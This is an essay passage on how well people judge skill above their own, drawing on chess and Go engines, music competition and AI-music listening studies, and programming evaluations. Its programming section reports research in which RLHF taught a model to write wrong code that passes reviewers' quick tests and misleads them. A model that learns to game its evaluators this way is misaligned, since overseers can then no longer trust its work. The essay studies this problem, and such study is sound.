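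Elo ratings can't describe this situation because they rank players in a single order. KataGo is rated above professionals, who are rated above amateurs, yet the attacking program beats KataGo and loses to amateurs. KataGo's rating is still a good guide to its results against opponents who are trying to play good Go, and in ordinary games KataGo remains far stronger than any professional. The weakness hadn't shown up in earlier games because hardly anyone had played that way against it.

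Schaeffer and Plaat raised a milder version of this worry in 1997. They pointed out that Deep Blue had played only Kasparov and might have had trouble with the positional style of his rival Anatoly Karpov, but IBM retired the machine without testing this.

### What the professionals got right

The professionals' judgements of particular moves have held up fairly well. Kasparov was right that Deep Blue's bishop move was very strong. Nunn called one queen move in game 1 a serious error, and Komodo 8's analysis supported him 17 years later. Komodo also rated his suggestion at move 10 above Deep Blue's move, though it evaluated that move as perfectly playable, and Nunn had called it worse than useless. Their assessments differed more over a pawn advance at move 22. Nunn saw it as a desperate attempt to disturb a position that was going badly, while Komodo evaluated the position as about equal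 until Deep Blue played it.

Professionals also learned from the programs. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov wrote that people were "starting to play more like computers". Go players took up openings that teachers had discouraged for generations, such as invading a corner in the first few moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to evaluate more than five million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo's win, and players also tried more moves that nobody had played before. Because a program rated the moves, professionals who simply memorized the openings that programs play would also have scored better.

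Professionals could learn this way because a modern program shows its preferred move, the predicted continuation, and how it rates the alternatives. They can also try a different reply and see what goes wrong. Like Nguyen's student with his adviser, they can recognize a good idea they wouldn't have found themselves. A beginner can copy the move from the same screen, but usually can't see why the alternatives fail.

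## Music: competition winners, repeated recordings and machine compositions

A Go player who doubts a program's move can try another and see who wins, but no such test can settle whether a pianist played a sonata well. Anyone who reads music can count wrong notes, but finalists in international competitions play few of them, and listeners disagree about much else in a performance. The closest substitute for an outcome is an expert jury's verdict, so experiments on whether listeners can pick the winner also test the jury.

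### Picking a winner from six seconds

The psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay ran the best-known experiments of this kind for *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013). She collected six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten international classical competitions, most of them for piano, and asked people which of the three had won. Some people only heard the clips, some watched them with the sound off, and some watched them with the sound on. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

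*When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) summarises results in which 185 people with little or no experience of classical music picked the competition winner 28.8 per cent of the time from sound, 46.4 per cent from silent video and 35.4 per cent from both. A group of 103 professional musicians did no better, at 25.7, 47.0 and 29.5 per cent respectively. Few people would have predicted that silent video would give the best results. When Tsay let people choose their type of clip and offered a bonus for correct answers, 58.5 per cent chose sound alone and only about 14 per cent chose silent video.

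Viewers of the silent videos seem to have identified the winners by how they moved. They still found the winner 48.8 per cent of the time when Tsay reduced the videos to moving outlines. When she asked which performer was the most passionate, viewers of the silent videos chose the winner 59.6 per cent of the time. Better musicians may move with more conviction, or the juries, who were also watching, may have been swayed like everyone else by how passionate the players looked. Tsay had no measure of skill apart from the juries' choices, so her results can't separate these explanations.

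In one experiment, 35 professionals who heard only the sound picked the winner from three pianists 20.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right about 33 per cent of the time. They must have heard differences between the pianists and tended to prefer one who lost.

This may be partly an accident of which clips Tsay used. If all listeners preferred the same clip in each of the ten trios, and their favourites had nothing to do with who won, they would pick 3.3 winners out of ten on average. The standard deviation would be about 1.5, so a score of 20 or 50 per cent wouldn't be unusual. Recruiting more listeners wouldn't help, because they would be judging the same ten trios. Real listeners disagree, which makes large departures from chance less likely, but repeating the experiment with new clips would still be a much better test than adding listeners.

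### The same test with different clips

In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) tried both. They first gave nine of Tsay's ten trios to 375 people and found the same pattern, though silent video helped less than it had in her experiments. Scores on a test of musical hearing didn't predict who would pick the winners.

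In a second experiment, 300 people compared winners with runners-up, using new clips from the same competitions, the same musicians or both. This time, people did no better than chance with silent video. In a third experiment, 150 people compared winners with players whom the juries had eliminated in earlier rounds. People now did well with sound and no better than chance without it.

Vogt and colleagues ran their own version with 104 people, using 16- to 25-second clips from the semi-finals of four violin competitions. The three violinists in each trio played the same passage and were filmed from a similar angle. Participants again did best with silent video.

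| Experiment | Who competed | Chance | Sound only | Silent video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, novices | Three finalists | 33.3% | 28.8% | 46.4% | 35.4% |
| Tsay, professionals | Three finalists | 33.3% | 25.7% | 47.0% | 29.5% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | Three finalists | 33.3% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, new clips | Winner and runner-up | 50% | 44.6% | 51.1% | 42.6% |
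| Mehr and colleagues, wider gap | Winner and player eliminated early | 50% | 68.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Vogt and colleagues | Three semi-finalists | 33.3% | 35.1% | 50.5% | 38.0% |

Mehr and colleagues conclude that people don't generally rely on sight over sound, since small changes to the experiment made the effect disappear. They suggest that Tsay's clips may have happened to show more visual flair, or differed in camera angle or in how enthusiastic the audience looked. They also point out that if viewers can always rule out the weakest of three players and then guess between the other two, they will be right half the time without being able to recognize a winner.

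Vogt and colleagues' result is harder to explain by how the performances were filmed, but it comes from only four competitions. Results for groups of musicians are mixed. In *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, Wilbiks and Yi (2022) showed 96 novices the silent clips from Tsay's later study of ensembles. The novices were right 35.0 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. In a study of Japanese school brass bands, *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators’ musical experience and auditory-visual integration*, viewers of silent video were right 40.9 per cent of the time overall, somewhat better than chance. But participants who played in brass bands did no better than chance with sound, video or both.

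### Finalists are close by selection

Competitions eliminate weaker players in each round, which tends to leave finalists at adjacent skill levels. As with the practising surgeons in Michigan, the differences between the finalists may be smaller than the judges' errors.

The third experiment by Mehr and colleagues supports this, because listeners started to pick winners by ear once the gap was wider. It is also a counterexample to the ranking claim, although it used only five pairs of players. Both players in each pair had been good enough to enter a serious competition, and ordinary students still ranked them correctly about two times in three after hearing six seconds of sound.

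In 2023, Chiba and colleagues tested the idea with piano and Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese folk instrument. They predicted that sight would work better than sound for telling apart players of similar quality, and that sound would work better when players were further apart. The overall results fitted this prediction, but when they looked at each instrument separately, it held only for closely matched pianists and widely separated shamisen players.

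In Tsay's later study, however, people compared six-second clips of the world's top ten orchestras with clips of regional or university ones, a gap that ought to be easy to hear. They chose the top orchestra 53.0 per cent of the time from sound, no better than chance, and 64.3 per cent from silent video. Six seconds may be too short to hear differences between orchestras but long enough to see a grander hall or better concert dress. Or the listeners may have missed an audible difference.

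Specialists may hear more than other listeners. In the violin experiment, professional violin and viola players were significantly better at picking winners by ear than people who had never played either instrument, as one would expect of downward discrimination. But only six of the 104 participants were professional string players, so the result does little more than justify a larger study.

### Hearing differences in identical recordings

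An experiment can avoid relying on a jury by playing people the same recording several times and telling them that they are hearing different performances of a piece. Anyone who reports a difference is wrong, and many people do report one. *The Repeated Recording Illusion* (Anglada-Tort and Müllensiefen, 2017) presents a way to measure this, and to find out how much it depends on what people know about the performance and how much on their personality and background.

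Someone who hears differences between identical recordings will also imagine differences between two pianists, and these can hide a small real difference, as false alarms do in the chess model. A listener's confident explanation of how one pianist's phrasing was better than the other's is therefore weak evidence that they could tell the two apart in a blind test.

The listeners' mistake was understandable, however. The experimenter had told them that the performances differed, and people normally have no reason to doubt that. They may also notice different things on a second hearing, so their experience changes even though the recording doesn't. The illusion shows that people hear differences that aren't there. Whether they also miss real differences is a separate question, since a person could easily do both.

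### Playing order and the limits of a jury

Juries make mistakes too. At the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels, organizers draw the order of the pianists at random, so it is unrelated to their ability. Yet Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, found that over eleven competitions, pianists who played early tended to do worse. Judges may be holding back their highest marks in case someone better comes along, though the correlation doesn't show why.

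High scorers go on to have more successful careers, but this may not be an independent check on the jury. Concert promoters book prizewinners, and Ginsburgh and van Ours point out that a high score may itself bring success, whoever gets it.

A small bias can easily reverse the order of two nearly equal finalists, even if it could never put a bad pianist first. This limits what anyone can score in an experiment like Tsay's. Suppose a jury picks the best of three finalists 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks each of the other two equally often. A perfect listener would agree with the jury only 60 per cent of the time. A listener who is exactly as good as the jury, but makes independent mistakes, would agree with it 44 per cent of the time, because both would pick the best player 36 per cent of the time and make the same mistake 8 per cent of the time. If each picked the best player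 only half the time, they would agree 37.5 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

So people could have a fair amount of ability and still score about as badly as they did with Vogt and colleagues' violinists. The juries also heard much more than six seconds of one passage. Listeners probably did poorly more because the clips often contained little audible difference than because they lacked listening skill. But a lack of audible difference can't explain why professionals did clearly worse than chance with Tsay's clips, and it doesn't fit the orchestra results well.

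### A program that imitated Bach

In 1981 David Cope, a composer at the University of California at Santa Cruz, started work on EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), a program that writes music in the style of famous composers. In *Sounds Like Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describes its method as chopping up a composer's pieces and reassembling them. Each voice has to flow from note to note much as it does in the originals, and each fragment has to go in a place similar to the one it came from.

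In October 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces: one by Bach, one by the computer program EMI, and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. Larson's wife, the pianist Winifred Kerner, played all three. The audience took EMI's piece for Bach and Larson's for the computer's, as George Johnson reported in a New York Times article reposted as *Silicon Bach* (1998). Larson found it "very disconcerting" that a program could fool people this way.

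Hofstadter, who presided over the contest, had argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program could write music as powerful as the great composers' only if it had made its own way through the world and felt joy and loneliness. In 1995, he played through an EMI mazurka in the style of Chopin, whom he had revered all his life. He noticed a few small glitches, but if someone had told him a person wrote the piece, he would have had no doubt that it was expressive. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he considers three gloomy explanations: Chopin is shallower than he had thought, or music is, or the human mind is.

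A less gloomy explanation is that audiences were relying on features that are fairly easy to copy. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of EMI sounded like Bach to him, but that twenty or thirty seconds made no sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. Linda Burman-Hall, who had performed EMI's imitation of a Mozart concerto, thought the program imitated restrained and logical composers best and did worse with unpredictable ones such as Beethoven. Cope agreed that real Bach was still better, and called EMI's music beautiful but "maybe not profound".

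The Oregon vote is also weak evidence that people couldn't tell the difference. If everyone in the hall had guessed, EMI's piece would still have been voted the Bach about one time in three. Hofstadter ran a similar test at many lectures, and usually about two-thirds of the audience correctly identified the real Bach. With two pieces to choose from, that is the result to expect if a third of the audience could tell and the rest guessed. Expertise didn't always help. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty thought an EMI mazurka was genuine Chopin and the genuine one was the computer's.

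Even a unanimous vote wouldn't show how much of the credit belonged to EMI. Johnson doesn't report how anyone chose the piece for the concert. If the quality of a program's output follows a bell curve, the best of 100 pieces will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. A person who generates 100 pieces and plays the best one is testing their own judgment as well as the program. Bach and Larson could also throw away bad drafts, but they had to judge the drafts themselves.

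A good pianist can make a dull piece sound more interesting. The Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music* reports that EMI's first album used a Disklavier, a self-playing piano, and that Cope complained that the first three reviews were mainly about how stiff the playing was. In Oregon, Kerner played all the pieces, so the audience couldn't identify the program by mechanical playing. That made the comparison fairer, but it also means that EMI passed with the help of a human performer, who presumably knew which piece was her husband's.

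Another worry is that a program's music may sound like Bach because it contains rearranged fragments copied from his work. Hofstadter didn't think the mazurka was plagiarized, though he could only compare it with the Chopin he knew.

Passing for human is a bad measure of composing skill. The audience voted on who wrote the pieces, not on which was best, so the vote doesn't show that Larson, a music theorist, composed worse than the program.

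### Telling AI songs from human ones

Programs such as Suno and Udio now turn a written description into a finished recording with vocals, so the audience no longer hears a human performer. In November, the streaming service Deezer (2025) announced that 97 per cent of people couldn't tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music. The polling company Ipsos had played three tracks, two of them AI-generated, to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked whether each was AI-generated.

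The 97 per cent figure is less dramatic than it sounds. O'Brien points out in *97% of Participants Struggle to Identify AI-Generated Music in Listening Test* that anyone who got even one track wrong counted as failing. A listener who identifies 80 per cent of tracks correctly would still fail nearly half the time.

However, only 3 per cent passed, well below the 12.5 per cent expected if people had tossed a coin for each track, so most people probably shared a bias. If people called four tracks in five human, whatever they heard, about 3 per cent would pass (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). That would fit people who assume a song is human unless something sounds wrong. This is only one possible explanation, and "don't know" answers, if Ipsos allowed them, would also have lowered the pass rate.

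The 9,000 people surveyed also heard only three tracks. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. A sample that large gives a precise result for these three recordings, but not for AI music in general.

Deezer benefits from an alarming survey result. It has built a tool to detect AI music, has applied for two patents on it, and advertises itself as the only streaming service that labels AI tracks. The press release announcing the survey also promotes the tool. This may explain why Deezer chose such a strict pass mark for its headline, though it doesn't make the 97 per cent figure false.

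AI music's low share of streams on Deezer is weak evidence that listeners dislike it, because Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations. Deezer said in 2025 that AI tracks made up 34 per cent of daily uploads but only about 0.5 per cent of streams, and that up to 70 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* reports that AI tracks were more than half of new uploads by July 2026.

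In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) paired Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent artists from before Suno existed. They analysed answers from 308 listeners, who could say that the first song was AI, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't tell. Among those who named one song, 53 per cent were right when the pairs were random, which is no better than chance. When the paired songs were very similar in style, 66 per cent were right, rising to 75 per cent for songs with lyrics.

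Similar songs were easier to tell apart. A metal song and a pop song differ in so many ways that a listener doesn't know which differences matter, but when two pop songs have much the same beat and instruments, a slightly artificial voice is easier to notice. Listeners often mentioned the vocals when explaining their choices.

In this study, people who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a correct answer, compared with those who had played for less than a year. Knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Formal musical education didn't help. Familiarity with how AI recordings sound can quickly go out of date, however. A more advanced version of Suno was available by the time the study came out, according to Scientific American.

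Removing the vocals and the production makes the task harder even for musicians. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026), 71 people with musical training heard 18 short melodies. A composer had written some, a program trained on his earlier melodies had generated others, and the rest were the program's melodies with his revisions. Listeners correctly identified the human melodies 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and did hardly better than chance on the other two kinds. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helps. It also doesn't show that the program could compose as well as a master, because the program was imitating only the melodies of one composer.

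### What a test of composing would need

In all of these experiments, listeners judge who made the music. According to *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), researchers also have listeners rate overall quality, creativity, melody or harmony, which is closer to a test of skill. Figueiredo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Grötschla and colleagues in which people generally preferred AI songs to matched songs by independent artists. This is evidence that AI music can be pleasant to listen to, but it doesn't show how the AI songs would compare with a leading songwriter's work, or whether experienced songwriters would have agreed with the listeners.

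Ratings are only useful if listeners don't know who made the music. Cope found that listeners who had obviously been moved by EMI's pieces would stop admitting it once he told them about the program. *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, a 2026 study, likewise found that attributing music to AI can make people less likely to imagine a story as they listen. Hiding the source helps, but people still guess. Chang and Jing's listeners rated melodies differently depending on who they thought had written them, even among melodies the program had written. Their guesses may have influenced their ratings, or they may have based their guesses partly on how much they liked the music.

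Setting composers a specific task gives judges something clearer to assess. In *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, 300 people tried to identify the emotion that each piece was meant to express. They recognized rage in 78.4 per cent of cases when a person had composed the music and 53.0 per cent when an AI had. For grief, the figures were much closer, at 92.2 and 88.0 per cent. This test is nearly an outcome check, because nobody has to decide whether the music is good. But a composer could pass it with crude clichés, such as a slow cello for grief.

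To test whether a program composes as well as a strong composer, researchers would give the same brief to it and to several composers of clearly different standing. Each would submit the same number of pieces, chosen under the same rules, and the same musicians would perform them all. The pieces would have to be long enough to expose the kind of wandering Hofstadter noticed after twenty seconds. The researchers would also have to check them for copying.

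The judges would need testing first. If experienced composers, listening blind, can't agree on which human composers are better, their verdict on the computer program is worth little. Playing them the same recording twice under different labels would show how often they hear differences that aren't there. Using a new random order for each judge would stop any piece from benefiting from its position.

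Above all, the test would need many pieces. If good judges prefer the stronger composer's piece 60 per cent of the time, the test needs about 65 independent pairs of pieces to give the stronger composer a 95 per cent chance of coming out ahead. Playing the same three pieces to a larger audience would not be a substitute.

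## Programming: working code, good code and what a reviewer can see

Anyone can run a program and see what happens, which gives programming an outcome check that music lacks. This check is weaker than the result of a chess game, because a program that works today may fail tomorrow on an input that nobody has tried. Running a program also doesn't show how easy it is to change. People go on changing programs for years, and some are much easier to change than others.

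A person can judge a program by running it, checking it with tests or reading its code. Running it shows how it behaves on the inputs the person happens to try. Tests are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected answers, so their reliability depends on who chose the inputs and answers. The code determines what the program will do on every input, but only programmers can read it, and even they miss a lot.

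### Two programs that pass the same demonstration

Suppose two programmers each write a line of code to decide whether a year is a leap year. One writes

`year % 4 == 0`

and the other writes

`year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

where `%` gives the remainder after division and `!=` means "is not equal to". The second version is right. Century years are leap years only if they divide by 400, so 2000 was one and 2100 won't be.

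The two versions give the same answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. A customer watching a demonstration of a booking website will see no difference between them, and neither will anyone who uses the site in the next seventy years.

Tests may not help either. The versions disagree in 3 years out of every 400, so 100 tests on randomly chosen years have a 47 per cent chance of missing the fault (0.9925 to the power of 100). A tester who knows the century rule needs only one test, the year 1900, but one who doesn't might list 1900 as a leap year in the expected answers, and then the correct program would fail.

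A reader who knows the rule will spot the fault at once, but one who doesn't may well prefer the faulty version, because it is shorter and the extra conditions in the correct version look unnecessary.

A program can also be correct but hard to change. Suppose a third programmer uses the right rule but copies it into 30 places. Users see nothing wrong, and every test passes. If the company later needs a different calendar, somebody has to find all 30 copies and will probably miss one.

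### Graham's argument about looking up

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham made an early version of the claim that people recognise what is below their own level more easily than what is above it. In *Beating the Averages* (2001), he imagines someone who works in a middling programming language called Blub. The Blub programmer can tell that weaker languages are weaker because they lack features he uses. When he looks at stronger ones, he sees "merely weird languages" (*Hackers & painters*, 2004). He takes them to be about as powerful as Blub, with some complicated extras that he doesn't miss because he thinks in Blub.

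The Blub programmer is like the judge who marks other people's tests by their own answers, and like the reader who thinks the century rule is clutter. But he is an invented character, so the argument is an illustration, not evidence. It also assumes we already know which language is stronger. Alarming Development's *The Myth of the Super Programming Language* disputes this, arguing that differences in performance come almost entirely from the programmers. On this view, unusual languages are well regarded because very able people choose them. If so, the Blub programmer might be right to be unimpressed by those languages.

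Even if Graham is right about languages, he may exaggerate how stuck the Blub programmer is. A colleague could take a problem the programmer has struggled with and solve it in five lines of the stronger language. The programmer might then see the point of a feature he would never have asked for, like Nguyen's student with his adviser.

### Ten minutes to judge a program

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, and developers can accidentally train an AI model to exploit the shortcuts that reviewers take. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. If the raters can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, training rewards both.

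In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two models that are small by current standards. Their programming problems were algorithmic and came with an average of 34 tests each, and they counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them. They didn't have enough human ratings to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this substitute because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

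The stand-in, whether a program passed two easy tests, correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different evaluators (0.63). Correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49. So even before the training could exploit anything, the evaluators' approval was a better guide to whether a program passed those two tests than to whether it worked.

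Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a confident correct verdict. They approved the programs from after the training 14.3 percentage points more often, although those programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The researchers also ran two experiments in which 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage.

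| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Reading, ratings of answers to similar questions | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, public votes on chatbots | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |

The students took at least as much care with the later programs, since they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But their methods worked less well because the programs had changed. Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, whereas afterwards some wrong programs passed all of a student's three to five tests. The later programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate parts, so students who couldn't follow the code relied more on their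 tests.

In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier one passed 58.3 per cent of the full test set, but its mistake was easy to find because the code was neatly organized. The later one passed only 26.8 per cent, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote and looked better, partly because it was harder to read.

A check becomes less useful once a model has trained on it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all programs are correct, and a simple test passes every correct program and a fifth of the wrong ones. Then 83 per cent of the programs that pass are correct (0.5 out of 0.6). If training raises the share of wrong programs that pass to four-fifths without making any more programs correct, the figure falls to 56 per cent (0.5 out of 0.9). A pass looks the same to the reviewer as before, but a program that passes is now only slightly more likely to be correct than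 the 50 per cent expected without the test.

The programming experiment is fairly weak evidence about human approval, because the model never trained on human votes. It also had only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more mistakes after the model's training, but the average increase was barely statistically significant. Wen and colleagues didn't test stronger evaluators or allow more time, so an expert with a few hours might have caught most of the wrong programs. When they trained models on correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often, which supports their explanation that the weak reward caused the problem. The experiment doesn't show how often today's much larger models mislead reviewers.

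### Developers who felt faster

The students were judging unfamiliar code in a hurry. But experienced developers working on their own projects also misjudged whether a tool was saving them time, which sounds like a much simpler question.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

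Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

Developers couldn't tell from timing their own work that AI had slowed them down, even though timing is about as simple as an outcome check can be. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who took two hours with it couldn't know that the task would have taken less time without it. Seeing the difference requires comparing times across many tasks. The developers may also have judged by effort, since waiting for a model and correcting its code may feel easier than writing the code themselves.

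The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools in one kind of work. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google, which estimated that AI features made 96 engineers about 21 per cent faster at a complex task, though with a wide margin of error. In February 2026, METR reported that a follow-up with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but it didn't trust the estimate, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

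The gap between the developers' beliefs about their speed and their measured times is more relevant here than whether AI slowed them down. They were judging a tool's effect on their own work, not somebody else's skill, so the trial isn't direct evidence for or against the ranking claim. But it does show that people with years of experience in a field can misjudge a result that nobody has measured.

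### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

AI-written code can pass the tests and still need work, which is one reason AI might save less time than expected. METR studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a patch, a code change meant to fix the problem, and automated tests determine whether it passes. In real projects, maintainers, the people in charge of the code, also read each patch and decide whether to accept it.

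METR paid four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI patches for 95 of the problems. Five models wrote the AI patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly all of these patches had already passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers which patches were written by AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, although all of them had been accepted the first time. So reviewers at the same skill level disagree a good deal about what is acceptable, as competition juries do. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a rate of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly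 half the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was about 35 points.

The adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could easily be 13 points higher or lower than 68 per cent, and METR's error margins don't account for this. Some maintainers may have recognized a human patch that their project had already accepted, which would inflate the human rate and make the models look worse than they should. But METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

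Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, although they had passed the tests. Others worked, but the maintainers objected to their quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A user would never notice these faults in quality, but they matter to whoever has to change the code next.

The maintainers could also see differences between models that the tests hardly showed. Out of 95 problems, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. But METR found that the quality of GPT-5's code was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, and that Sonnet 4.5 had improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

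An expert's yes-or-no verdict can also hide progress. Maintainers accepted Opus 4's patches hardly more often than those of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the newer model's failures were much less serious. On many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one produced a working solution in poor style.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The human patches averaged only about 17 changed lines, so the results may not carry over to larger changes, and newer models may do better. But the study shows that a test score of 60 per cent doesn't mean a project could use 60 per cent of the patches.

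### Tests that reject correct programs

The maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests. Tests can also fail correct code. For example, a tester who thinks 1900 was a leap year might write a test that fails a correct date function.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models had often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and estimated that about 30 per cent of its 731 tasks were broken.

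These benchmarks take their tests from real projects, where the programmer who made a change also wrote tests to check that specific change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that such tests can be too strict for judging other solutions. For example, if a problem report asks for a clearer error message but the test requires the original programmer's exact words, a model that writes a different but equally clear message will fail. The required wording was either in a discussion between the maintainers or known only to the programmer.

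OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the 500. METR looked for the same fault on a smaller scale by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests. It found that the tests had rejected a good patch on only one of 27 problems. These findings are compatible because a patch that fails an overly strict test can still be wrong.

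Flaws of this kind matter most when the models are good. If the 82 flawed tests rejected everything except the original wording, a perfect programmer who had never seen the original patches would score about 84 per cent. A weaker model that had seen the patches in training could score higher by reproducing details that nobody could have worked out. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems, so a higher score near the top of the scale may reflect better recall rather than better programming.

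An outcome check spares the user from judging quality only because whoever wrote the check had already judged it. Checking a program may still be easier than writing one, but the person who writes the check needs to know the field, and a layperson can't tell from the score whether they do.

### A change too large to read

Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun raises the question of how anyone can judge code that is too long to read. Bun, which Sumner created, is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust.

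*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the rewrite took 11 days. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and benefits if people think the rewrite went well.

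The finished change added just over a million lines. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read it. Sumner read a lot of it next to the Zig original, but relied mainly on other checks. After one copy of Claude had written each piece, two more copies received only the change and instructions to assume it was wrong and find out how. Sumner monitored whether these reviewers were catching real differences. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of fixing the code by hand.

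Sumner also had Bun's test suite, which contains about 60,000 tests with more than a million individual checks. The suite is written in a third language, so it could run on both versions. He merged the change once every test had passed on all six platforms.

A translated program is much easier to judge than a new one, because the old version shows what it should do. Reviewers of Bun's Rust rewrite only have to check whether it behaves the same way. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well among the conditions for repeating such a rewrite, but most software has neither.

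Even so, the translation introduced at least 19 faults, all of which Sumner's team had fixed by July. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one place, the Zig code added a file to a list inside a command called `assert`, which checks that something is true. The Rust version did the same inside `debug_assert!`. Rust keeps that command in the version that developers test, which worked, but removes it and anything inside it from the version that users receive. The file was therefore never added to the list in the users' version, and a feature broke for some projects.

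A reader who doesn't know this detail of Rust will think the two lines match. Its familiar look made this fault easy to miss, whereas Graham's Blub programmer misses things because they look strange.

Another fault was more like the leap-year bug. Claude had left a temporary number in the code, which reduced how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. That limit is still high, but some real projects exceeded it.

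### Whether the tests were good enough

Andrew Kelley created Zig, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his main objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) is a good one. He asks why the old code had so many bugs that Bun's tests hadn't caught, if those tests are thorough enough to justify a million new lines.

The tests didn't have to catch everything to be useful, because they could show that the new version did what the old one did in a very large number of cases. Many of the old bugs involved memory, such as using a piece of memory after the program had given it up, and these bugs often appear only in rare circumstances. Sumner switched to Rust mainly because its compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many mistakes of this kind before anyone runs a test.

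But the compiler can't guarantee the safety of code that the programmer marks as "unsafe". Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated report from a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It also listed functions that Bun wrongly presented as safe. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes an outside report of one such function, which let apparently safe code read memory the program had already released. Kelley's objection still applies to such code until somebody checks it another way. By July, according to Sumner, about 4 per cent of the Rust code was inside unsafe blocks. The team had also begun feeding random inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock, which led to about 15 fixes in 100 billion runs.

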